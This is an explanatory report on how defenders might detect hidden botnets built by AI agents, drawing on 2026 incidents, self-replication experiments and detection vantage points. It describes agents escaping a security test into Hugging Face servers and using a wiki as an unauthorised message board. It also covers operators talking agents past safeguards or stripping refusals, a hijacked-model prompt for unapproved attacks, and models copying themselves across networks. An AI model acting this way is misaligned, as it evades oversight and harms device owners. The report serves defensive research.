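# Detecting Hidden Networks of Compromised Devices Built by AI Agents

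## Botnets, implants and the concern about AI agents

A botnet is a set of compromised devices that one operator can direct together over the internet. Most are ordinary devices such as home routers, security cameras, video recorders and office computers. Their owners keep using them and usually notice nothing, while the operator uses their connections to flood websites with traffic, send spam, steal information or disguise where other attacks come from. Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years. A newer concern, which arose in 2026, is that AI agents might build them faster than people can, or build them without being asked. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over many steps with software tools.

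A recent police action illustrates the ordinary scale of botnets. On 19 March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it had acted with German and Canadian authorities against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. According to a Chinese explainer, 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026; roughly, "How frightening is the 'botnet' Amodei speaks of?"), the operators sold other criminals access to the devices and used the devices for hundreds of thousands of attacks, some with extortion demands.

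### One router, from break-in to command

A home router is a small computer, with its own operating system and storage, that sits between a household and the rest of the internet. To compromise it, an intruder needs a way to run commands on it, and a password is often enough. Mirai, the malware behind the best-known botnet of 2016, searched the internet for devices and tried common factory usernames and passwords on them. Early versions carried only 64 combinations. These were enough to infect more than 65,000 devices on the first active day and more than 600,000 at the peak that November, according to 字母榜. The other usual way in is a flaw in the router's software, which the manufacturer may have fixed years ago in an update the owner never installed.

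A single break-in is of limited use if the intruder cannot get back in. Lasting unauthorised access is called a foothold. On a router, the foothold is often an implant, which is software or just a changed setting that lets the intruder return. Mirai ran only in working memory, so a restart removed it, although an unprotected router could then be broken into again in the same way. More durable implants survive a restart, but otherwise they need only contact the operator now and then, and fetch and run whatever the operator sends. The operator can send the attack tools on the day of the attack, so a technician who finds the implant beforehand may learn almost nothing about its purpose.

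Instructions reach the router through a route called the command channel. Its two basic designs are central, where every compromised device contacts the same server, and peer-to-peer, where the devices pass instructions to one another.

An invented example, which later calculations reuse, illustrates the difference. Suppose an operator controls 50,000 of 20 million routers, and both the compromised routers and the total are spread evenly over 40 internet providers. Each provider then serves 500,000 routers, of which 1,250 are compromised, or one in 400. If all the compromised routers check in daily with one central server, a provider that checks its connection records will find 1,250 customers contacting the same address every day. Anyone who seizes that server, or redirects its traffic to a sinkhole (a server that defenders run for this purpose), can count all 50,000 routers and cut them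 off from their operator.

In a peer-to-peer design, each router keeps a list of 20 other compromised routers, picked at random, and contacts those instead of a central server. The 1,250 routers at one provider then make 25,000 contacts a day, spread over about 50,000 addresses, an average of half a contact per address. No address stands out, and there is no central server to seize. This design also exposes the network, because every captured router contains the addresses of 20 more, and an investigator can follow the lists from one device to the next. Peer-to-peer networks are also harder to build and slower to control, which is one reason operators have never stopped using central servers. Some operators combine the two designs.

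A latent network is a set of footholds under common direction that nobody has yet used for visible harm. If a hundred unconnected criminals had broken into those 50,000 routers, providers would have a serious security problem but no network to find, because the routers would not be under common direction. A network can be latent even if its routers check in with the operator every day, because "latent" means only that it has not yet been used for visible harm. The latent phase ends when the operator uses the routers to do something like knock a hospital's website offline, or rents them to someone who does.

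### Who, or what, is building it

AI agents could enter this picture in three quite different ways, and public discussion tends to run them together.

The least speculative scenario is that a criminal group or a state puts agents to work on a botnet it already wants. Attackers certainly use agents. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in 2025, in which hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) covers several newer cases, described by researchers at Google and Anthropic in September 2026, in which both state hackers and profit-seeking ones used groups of agents to automate attacks. Some attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards switched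 to open models. Researchers at the firm Calif also used AI models to help build a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without a click from anyone. These intrusions and the worm demonstration did not create router botnets, but they involved most of the skills that a botnet requires. In this scenario, a person directs the agents for a purpose, and police can look for that person.

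A stranger possibility is that agents would build a network on their own while pursuing some other task. Captured devices are useful for many ends because they supply computing power, extra internet addresses and ways around restrictions, so an agent under strong pressure to succeed might collect them without intending any damage. Two incidents made this easier to believe in 2026. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used a programmers' wiki as an unauthorised message board.

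Not everyone accepts the word "rogue" for such behaviour. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the test's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Both may well be right, and this matters for deciding who should answer for the damage. It matters less to the owner of the router, since a foothold that an agent left while pursuing a test score works as well as any other. Somebody can switch the agents off as long as the model runs on computers that its maker or a paying customer controls, but the footholds remain, and whoever discovers them next can use them.

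In the remaining scenario, the model operating the network runs on the captured machines themselves, so it has no central off switch. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay a halfway stage in which an agent runs on an outside cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for it or by hiding among a paying customer's workloads, and could then hack more hardware from there. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected in the same article that the current "smart versions" of these models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He added that the fear would be more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

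Some evidence of that kind arrived less than three weeks later, on 12 October, when Anthropic published experiments with models of 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model; the leading models have many more). *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that these models could already do many of the individual tasks that self-replication requires, but struggled to complete the whole sequence reliably. The experiments also demonstrated replication across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could gather the computing power they need from cheap internet-connected devices, and that at their historical rate of improvement they could be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away. *AI could soon spread through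 cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) likewise describes the prospect as possibly "just months away".

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, arguing that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, mainly about the idea of a worm that can work out how to break into each new device. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but should not be treated as a prediction. Ji told Reuters of its likelihood: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

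Anthropic's tests resolve about half of Thickstun's objection. A model does not have to be large to spread, but the models that fit on modest hardware could not yet do the whole job dependably. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's much larger models. A network that runs a capable operator on its own compromised devices would need a model that is small enough to fit on them and can still do the whole job dependably.

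### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought this concern to wide attention on 12 September 2026 with a claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the other is the Hugging Face incident. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, publicly agreed within hours on the need to pace development.

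Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", though his argument mentions the botnet only once. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects that figure to keep growing if AI gains power without adequate safeguards.

Amodei's forecast is more conditional than most retellings of it. He imagines a swarm of agents about as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident (as ready to pursue aims that nobody gave them) but more capable. He describes what such a swarm could do, without claiming that one will exist or would act. The forecast also assumes that AI capabilities keep accelerating. Counted from publication, its window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether the forecast is right.

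The passage gives no probability for the worry and does not define "taking over", which could mean controlling a certain share of all devices, controlling the main networks or being able to shut services down. "Persistent" might mean surviving a restart or surviving a year of police work. The passage also does not specify where the swarm's models would run, which determines whether anyone could switch them off.

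Security specialists quickly pointed to these gaps. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible and expensive, even for AI agents, because the internet consists of disparate networks and technologies. Dhamani finds it more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can assert such plots if they don't have to show how they would become reality. Sabin adds that the forecast appears to extrapolate from a hacking test in which OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. Unlike an old-fashioned botnet, a swarm also needs models and computing power, which cost money and leave their own traces.

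Others argue that agents could do serious damage without compromising the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today, and that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. A supplier's update reaches all its customers at once, even if their systems otherwise differ. This happened by accident in 2024, when one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could do a lot of harm.

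Madduluri's argument supports the damage figure in Amodei's sentence better than it supports the takeover. The 2024 failure was an outage that gave nobody control of anything, and when an intruder comes in through a supplier, defenders have one obvious place to look and one company that can push out a fix. Dhamani's point about variety holds for any single method of attack, which works only on the devices it fits. It is weaker for agents that can work out a different way into each kind of device, which is what worried Li about self-spreading models. On present evidence, agents can do this only partly.

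Notch's complaint is the hardest to answer. An agent that escapes a test would still need to take several steps to build a botnet that controls the internet: break into a very large number of devices, keep access to them for months, direct them together, and avoid detection throughout. The Hugging Face incident is evidence about escape, intrusion and coordination. Amodei's sentence offers only the expectation that more capable agents would manage to keep access to a vast number of devices.

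These objections have less force against smaller networks, though. Mirai infected more than 600,000 devices using a short list of passwords, and the four botnets of March 2026 held three million, all without anything like a takeover of the internet. An agent-built network of 50,000 routers would be small by comparison but could still do serious harm. Whether defenders could find a network of that size matters whether or not Amodei's forecast is right.

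### Why the quiet phase matters

Cleaning a compromised router takes about the same work before an attack as after it. Somebody has to reset it, update its software and change its password, or replace it. After an attack, however, the victims have already suffered the damage, providers must work in a hurry, and an operator who knows that defenders are looking has reason to use the remaining devices while they last. In the latent phase, before an attack, defenders can test a remedy on a few routers and prepare to cut off all 50,000 together.

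Defenders have usually learned of botnets from what those botnets did. Mirai began to spread in August 2016 and became widely known through the floods of traffic it sent in September and October. A joint study involving the internet company Cloudflare retraced its growth only in 2017. The four botnets that US authorities struck in March 2026 had already launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, according to the authorities. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, was one exception. Its makers hardly used it, but it spread too aggressively to be overlooked.

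The historical record is also biased, because it contains only the botnets that somebody noticed. A network whose operator built it slowly, never used it and eventually let it lapse would not appear in it, so past cases cannot show how many latent networks have existed or exist now. A patient operator, human or otherwise, avoids the traffic floods and spam that gave most earlier botnets away. Defenders then have to look for the break-ins themselves, the changes left on each device, and the traffic needed to coordinate thousands of compromised devices.

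## What an agent-built network needs and what traces it leaves

Like any botnet, an agent-built network needs a way into devices, footholds on them and a command channel. It also needs a working AI model, computers to run it on, and money or accounts to pay for them. Meeting each of these six needs leaves traces, but several kinds of trace stop appearing once the network is complete, so a defender who starts looking late will find only some of them.

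### Six needs, one by one

To enter 50,000 routers, an intruder has to try many more. If one attempt in 20 succeeds (an invented rate), the intruder makes a million attempts, or 25,000 at each of the 40 internet providers in the running example. A router's own log may contain failed logins. The connections appear in the providers' flow records, which summarise who connected to whom, when and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. Some attempts reach honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to study attackers. The attempts end when the network stops growing. After that, investigators have only old records, if anyone kept them, and those records also contain other intruders' probing.

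A foothold has to persist, so it usually leaves a lasting trace on the device, such as an implant or an added login key. Someone who can examine the device can look for the change by comparing the device with a clean one, but an internet provider cannot see the change from outside. Some footholds leave nothing on the device, because the operator can return using a password they know or a flaw that nobody will fix.

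The command channel produces traffic for as long as the devices check in, and the amount depends on how often they do. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a small botnet in which each machine requested instructions from its server every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. If all 50,000 routers did the same, the server would receive 10,000 requests per second. If they checked in once a day, the server would receive one request every 1.7 seconds, and each router would add a single short connection to the thousands that its household makes anyway, but an order could take a day to reach every device.

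To choose the next step of an intrusion, an AI model needs the goal, a list of its tools and the results so far. Whoever runs the model can therefore read the plan in the requests sent to it, and AI companies look for such requests from their customers. If operators run a model on their own hardware, no outsider sees the requests. An idle network may not need a model, because a short ordinary program can answer the daily check-ins.

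An agent's use of computing power shows up as load on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) and as charges on someone's bill. Getting servers and internet addresses takes an account, a payment or a theft. The records outlast the activity. A hosting company may still have the customer's details a year later, and a rented command server needs renewal even if it does almost nothing.

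| Need | Trace | Who could see it | While the network is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to devices | Probing, failed logins, attempts to exploit flaws | Device owners, internet providers, honeypot operators | Stops; old records may survive |
| Lasting access | Implant, changed setting, added login key | Anyone who can examine the device | Remains, unless the operator relies on a stolen password or an open flaw |
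| Command channel | Repeated contact with a server or with other devices | Internet providers, hosting companies | Usually remains, at a much lower rate |
| Working model | Requests containing goals and tools; a large model file | Model provider, or the owner of the machine that runs the model | Can stop |
| Computing power | GPU load, electricity use, bills | Cloud companies, owners of hijacked machines | Can stop, unless the devices themselves run the model |
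| Money or accounts | Payments, registrations, use of stolen keys | Hosting companies, payment companies, victims who receive the bill | Renewals continue; records remain |

The traces most likely to outlast construction are therefore the conventional ones, footholds and check-ins. Traces specific to AI are most plentiful while agents are building the network. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how public information might reveal an AI system escaping control, adds another reason to look early: an agent's first attempts to gather resources may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer and to pace its activity.

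### Two operators and their agents

The botnet with the five-second check-ins is the best-documented case of an AI agent running a botnet. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro", covering 19 March to 21 April 2026. The criminal used Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a Gemini model run commands on a computer, to control eight machines in a dental clinic. The criminal asked in plain Russian which machines were online or what files the doctor's computer held, and the agent sent the commands to find out.

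On 23 March, after firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the old connections, the operator told the agent to study a migration guide and move the command server. The new server was running six minutes later, but when the operator came back from a break an hour and a half after that, no machine had reconnected. The agent eventually worked out that traffic was going to both the old server and the new one, and the operator switched the old one off. By 15:22 all the machines were back, two hours and 40 minutes after the move began.

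The operator wrote only 11% of the text in the logs, but chose the victims and the aims and carried out the step that fixed the migration. The agent wrote all the code, ran the commands and did about 90% of the troubleshooting. It refused to build a self-spreading tool that would infect as many machines as possible, even though the operator had talked it past its safeguards on other tasks. The operator dropped requests that the agent kept refusing. The logs are good evidence that an agent can run a botnet of eight machines, but almost no evidence about whether it could grow one to 50,000.

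The agent could produce new file names and addresses on request, so TrendAI recommends watching for behaviour that is likely to stay the same when these change, such as regular outbound polling and scripts running from unusual places. On the clinic's machines, a scheduled task restarted the implant, and in some cases the task was disguised as a software update.

The operator of a larger network supervised its agents much less. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a single operator in Taiwan who connected 12 AI agents, some to build and maintain infrastructure and others to scan and attack. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and the confirmed breaches, at universities and emergency services providers, exposed medical and personal data. After building the system, the operator told the agents not to bother anyone with questions, so they skipped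 a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

BOSSAI also had trouble finding a model that would help with hacking. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) refused hacking instructions too. The operator fell back on local models altered to remove their refusals. These were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes, and the agents produced more output than the operator could keep up with. Acronis describes a campaign of break-ins and theft rather than a latent network, but the same choice of model would arise for any network that agents build.

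### Rob T. Lee's leash

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sees that choice as an advantage for defenders. Sabin reports his argument that a swarm, unlike an ordinary botnet, needs models and computing power. If the attackers use commercial models, a company can monitor the activity and cut it off. They can avoid this by using open-weight models, but then they have to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee said.

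BOSSAI fits this well, since refusals pushed its operator to weaker tools and the shortage of computing power slowed those down. But open-weight models are improving quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, running on one GPU, succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5.0 on a desktop computer.

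The cost of computing seems to be a weak restraint on a network of moderate size. Air and colleagues put the rent of a suitable GPU at one to two dollars an hour. Suppose the 50,000 routers in the example span 50 models, and an agent needs ten hours to find a way into each model. An ordinary script can then repeat the method on every router of that model. The agent works for 500 hours in total, which costs $500 to $1,000. The number of models and the hours per model are invented, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion much. The rental account matters more to a defender than the price, because it gives investigators a customer to trace.

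Some attackers avoid paying for models by using other people's. Many owners of private model servers leave them open to the internet by mistake. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for operating open-weight models. Between March and May 2026, decoy servers run by Zenity Labs caught three separate operators using them to power hacking or reverse-engineering agents. SecurityWeek reports that criminals also hijack exposed model servers at scale and sell access to them. Other attackers use stolen keys. In one intrusion that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the attackers planted code to intercept model credentials as the victim entered them.

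The most ambitious example came to light in October. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the security company Symantec captured an agent's complete instructions with a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The instructions told whatever model received them to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding targets, breaking in, stealing credentials, installing cryptocurrency miners, and reinfecting machines that had been cleaned. They came with about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet.

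People wrote those instructions and built the tools, but the model was supposed to carry out the attack. The decoy recorded the request without acting on it, so how well the attack would have worked is unknown. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, but most were attempts to find open model services, try stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files. The total is evidence of heavy demand for other people's models, but it is a poor measure of how many agents like this one exist.

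Hijacking defeats the cost part of Lee's argument and lets the operator avoid a provider's account bans. But it also reveals the operator's instructions to whoever runs the hijacked server. In this case, the operators sent their working instructions to a machine that turned out to belong to Symantec. Any of the 175,000 exposed servers could in principle keep the same kind of record, although an owner who has left a server open to the internet probably doesn't read its logs.

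A simpler design avoids this constraint more thoroughly by keeping the agents off the captured devices. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, analyzes a peer-to-peer botnet program of this kind. The same program can act as the controller or as an ordinary bot, but only the controller uses a model. It sends information about itself and the botnet to GLM-5.2 through a hosting service run by Nvidia, and turns some of the answers into a queue of proposed actions. A human operator must approve queued actions that would have serious effects, but a few minor tasks such as logging can run automatically. The bots scan, spread and attack with conventional code.

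Nvidia could cut off that controller's access to the model, but the bots would still run the controller's commands, and the operator could type those by hand or connect another model. The same would hold for the 50,000 routers if agents broke into them from a rented server and left small implants behind. Lee's leash can therefore slow or expose agents while they build and direct a network, but it cannot remove the malware from the compromised devices.

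### Models that copy themselves

Outside companies would have the least control over the network if captured machines ran the model, since the operator would then need neither a model provider nor a rented computer. Researchers have been testing for some time whether agents can set up models on other computers. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's files, installing them on another computer, and staying there.

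The five leading models of the time could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep an agent running reliably. The study concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. It tested component skills rather than the whole chain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where the benchmark originated, explained this choice by saying that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but passing them all does not show that it can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that several of the component skills had improved by late 2025, though only in controlled, simplified environments.

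An agent can do well on the separate steps and still rarely complete the whole chain. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, recorded eight milestones for each attempt in their 2026 tests. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, always reached the first four, which cover breaking in, but it failed so often at copying and starting the model that only 2 of 36 attempts produced a working copy. Its success rates at the eight steps average 78%, but it completed the whole task in only 6% of attempts. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) still estimates this ability from sub-task results, so its estimates depend heavily on how it combines them.

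Success rates for the whole chain have nevertheless risen fast. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, produced a working copy of an open-weight Qwen model in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse. It copied Qwen because Claude has no access to its own files. In a separate run, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to copy itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw.

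A human wrote one prompt at the start of that run and did not intervene again. But the researchers had already rented all four machines, given each target a single easy flaw, and stored its login details where the agent could find them. They also told the agent which address to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The copying left large traces, including new model-serving processes and, for the biggest Qwen model, a transfer of about 119 gigabytes. Both can look routine at a company that works with AI.

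A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) removed several of those supports in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released a worm driven by an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, without telling it which flaws the machines had. In 15 seven-day runs with no human involvement after launch, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

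Copies on small devices sent prompts to captured machines with GPUs, which ran the model. A few strong machines can therefore serve many weak ones, which partly answers Thickstun's objection that very little of the world's infrastructure could host a capable model. Defenders can look for this traffic, because security cameras don't normally exchange long messages with GPU servers.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the worm a lot of help. They built an elaborate framework to keep a modest model on track, with separate stages, a structured memory and ready-made tools. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran defensive software. Single attempts often failed, but surviving copies of the worm retried difficult targets until something worked. Low success rates may therefore slow such a worm without stopping it, though each failed attempt gives someone another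 chance to notice it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, is more cautious and describes the gap between component tasks and replication under realistic constraints as "substantial". On this point it covers only two studies, both from 2025, so it leaves out the Palisade chain and the worm. Its standard is still fair, because neither of those later experiments had the model obtain its own resources over a long period while someone tried to stop it.

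Anthropic's October tests covered cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device. GLM-5.2, the model that ToxNetV2 consults, and stronger models completed the full replication sequence. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from that simplified test. Zhou and Freeman think that a network built this way may spread slowly, taking days to double in size.

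A network that doubled every three days would grow from one device to 50,000 in about 47 days. The devices would probably be television boxes rather than home routers, because a nine-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even in a common compressed format, far more than most home routers can store. Downloading the model would look like streaming a film. But if each box passes the model on to the next, it also has to upload 4.5 gigabytes to another home, which television boxes hardly ever do, and the internet provider's flow records would show the upload.

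## Choosing where to watch

If a television box uploaded an AI model to another home, its owner almost certainly wouldn't notice, and neither would a security company that monitors office computers. Defenders have to choose their vantage points (the places from which they look for traces) before they know what kind of network they are looking for. Six vantage points cover devices and their traffic.

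| Vantage point | What it records | While a network spreads | While it is idle | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software on the device | Files, settings, running programs | Break-ins, new implants | Implants that the software recognises | Device owner, security company |
| Flow records | Who connected to whom, when, how much | Probing and check-ins | Check-ins | Internet and backbone providers |
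| Domain-name lookups | Which server names a device asked for | Lookups of the command server | The same lookups, often fewer | Whoever runs the lookup service, usually the internet provider |
| Network telescope | Traffic arriving at unused addresses | Random probing | Nothing | Universities, research networks |
| Honeypot | What an intruder does to a decoy | Break-in methods, malware | Orders, if the decoy has joined the network | Security companies, researchers |
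| Internet-wide scan | How each public address responds | Newly opened services | Services the intruder left open | Scanning companies |

### Small devices and the missing inside view

Security software has the closest view because it runs on the device itself. It compares files with known malware and watches for programs that behave oddly. At the dental clinic, it had begun to block the botnet's connections.

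Home routers, cameras and video recorders almost never run such software. Most have little spare memory, no screen to show a warning and an owner who hasn't logged in since the day they bought the device. They stay on day and night, many accept connections directly from the internet, and they remain in use for years after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. This makes them useful to hackers. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), published with 15 partner agencies, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it believes most Chinese state-linked hackers now route their activity through networks made up mainly of home and small-office routers and smart devices. The group Volt Typhoon used one such network, made up mainly of Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security fixes.

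Even full access to a device may not reveal that it is compromised. In November 2026 Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, and The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that Google linked the backdoor to the manufacturer, Videostrong. The backdoor was part of the firmware, the software built into a device, so a technician who compared a suspect box with a new one of the same model might find no difference. A network like this can also grow without probing the internet for victims, so telescopes and honeypots may record nothing. AI agents are unlikely to control a factory, but they could buy or steal access to devices that left the factory already compromised.

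For most small devices, then, defenders have to work from outside.

### What internet providers can see

Flow records give the broadest outside view. *ChamaleoNet* (2025) compares monitoring methods and notes that flow records cover connections started by a provider's own customers, while a network telescope covers only traffic arriving from elsewhere. Flow records can therefore include the connection that an idle compromised router makes to its operator once a day.

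The records are often incomplete because many large networks can't log every packet (the small units in which data travels), so they log a sample. Suppose each of the 40 providers in the running example samples one packet in 1,000, and a daily check-in takes ten packets. A given router then has about a 1% chance of appearing in the records on any day, so about 12 of each provider's 1,250 compromised routers will appear. After a month, about 320 will have appeared at least once, which is a much better basis for a search if the operator hasn't changed servers and the provider has kept the data.

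Flow records tend to show only one address per household, so the provider can't tell the router from the television box behind it. Some command traffic also imitates harmless traffic. The Hacker News (2026) describes a botnet called Cling whose traffic, according to the security company Nozomi Networks, can resemble the messages that ordinary apps use to connect through home routers.

A company that carries traffic between many providers can see more than any one of them. Lumen (2026), which runs a large part of the internet's backbone, says it monitors more than 200 billion flow sessions and name lookups a day and has visibility into 99% of public IPv4 addresses, the older and still dominant kind. It doesn't see everything those addresses do, because much traffic never crosses its network.

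A backbone provider such as Lumen can detect a network of compromised devices before anyone knows its purpose. In August 2025, a Lumen algorithm flagged more than 10,000 ASUS devices that were contacting the same set of servers. Investigators traced the servers to a malicious file and then to a botnet they named KadNap, which later grew to more than 14,000 devices. Its purpose was unclear until Lumen's partner Spur tied it to a service that sells criminals access to other people's internet connections.

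KadNap hid its command servers behind a peer-to-peer system, which should have made it hard to find. In a true peer-to-peer system of this type, the last device before the command server changes over time, but KadNap's samples always led through the same two devices. More careful builders, human or AI, might not repeat this mistake.

Name lookups offer a narrower view of the same traffic. Before a device can contact a server by name, it has to ask a lookup service for the server's numerical address. The service can log these requests, and the log is much smaller than a log of all connections. The log doesn't help, though, if the implant already contains the numerical address, as Mirai's did until mid-September 2016. Some devices also send their lookups to an outside company instead of the internet provider, so that company has the records.

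### Unused addresses, decoys and scans

Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so almost everything that reaches a network telescope is probing, an error or a side effect of an attack. How much of a growing botnet the telescope records depends on how the botnet chooses its targets. The agents in the running example would have to probe a twentieth of all addresses to find a million of the 20 million routers by picking addresses at random. A telescope with 4.7 million addresses would receive about 235,000 of those probes, but it would receive none if the agents worked from a ready-made list of routers.

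Telescopes are also shrinking, because unused addresses have become valuable. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found 28 telescope projects, only 18 of which still seemed active. The telescope at Merit Network, a research network in Michigan, has given up 60% of its addresses since 2018. A smaller telescope takes longer to detect a worldwide scan and, according to *Merit Network Telescope* (2025), may miss brief or slow activity.

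The location of the addresses also matters. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared a large, well-known telescope, a smaller and little-known one, and 336 addresses rented from five cloud companies. Together, the three recorded about 941,000 scanners over about two weeks in April 2025, but only 0.6% appeared in all three. Much of that gap is due to size, since 336 addresses will miss most scanners by chance. But the cloud addresses also recorded 6,800 scanners that neither telescope did. Size can't explain this, because the largest telescope had more than ten million addresses, so those scanners were probably choosing their targets.

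A honeypot is a decoy that responds to intruders. Simple ones imitate a login prompt and record the passwords and commands that follow, while elaborate ones run a device's real software. Either kind can capture the malware itself, which a telescope can't, but only if the intruder tries the decoy and takes it for a real device. (Some newer decoys also try to determine whether the intruder is an AI agent, which is a separate problem.) A honeypot that nobody attacks provides no evidence about devices that were already compromised.

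In internet-wide scanning, a company such as Censys contacts every public IPv4 address, tries many ports (numbered entrances, each usually leading to one service), and records the responses. A scan can therefore find an idle router if the intruder has left a service open on it. Scanning doesn't give access to files or settings, and it generally can't reach devices behind a household's router.

### Mirai from six directions

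*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed seven months of Mirai's history from network telescope data, scans, honeypots, DNS lookups, intercepted attack commands and victims' records.

Merit's telescope provided the growth curve. Mirai's scanning program put the target's address into a field of each probe that normally holds a random number. This happens by chance about once in 4.3 billion packets, so the researchers expected about 86 false matches among the 370 billion packets the telescope collected, but they found 116.2 billion matches.

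On 1 August 2016, a single machine at a hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. Forty minutes later, 834 devices started scanning within one minute. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours, initially doubling about every 75 minutes. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in routers. By the end of February 2017, it had fallen to about 100,000.

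The matching probes came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the number of devices at the peak, because providers keep giving their customers new addresses. Adding up addresses over months would therefore greatly overestimate the botnet's size. To get those figures, the researchers counted only the devices that were actively scanning at the start of each hour.

A telescope can't show what kind of device is probing it, so the team used Censys scans to find out. The scans were of limited help because Mirai closed several of the services that a scanner would contact, and because devices changed addresses during a full scan, which took more than a day. The team used only responses recorded within 20 minutes of a device's own scanning, and could identify the device behind 31.5% of those responses. Most of the identified devices were cameras, video recorders and routers.

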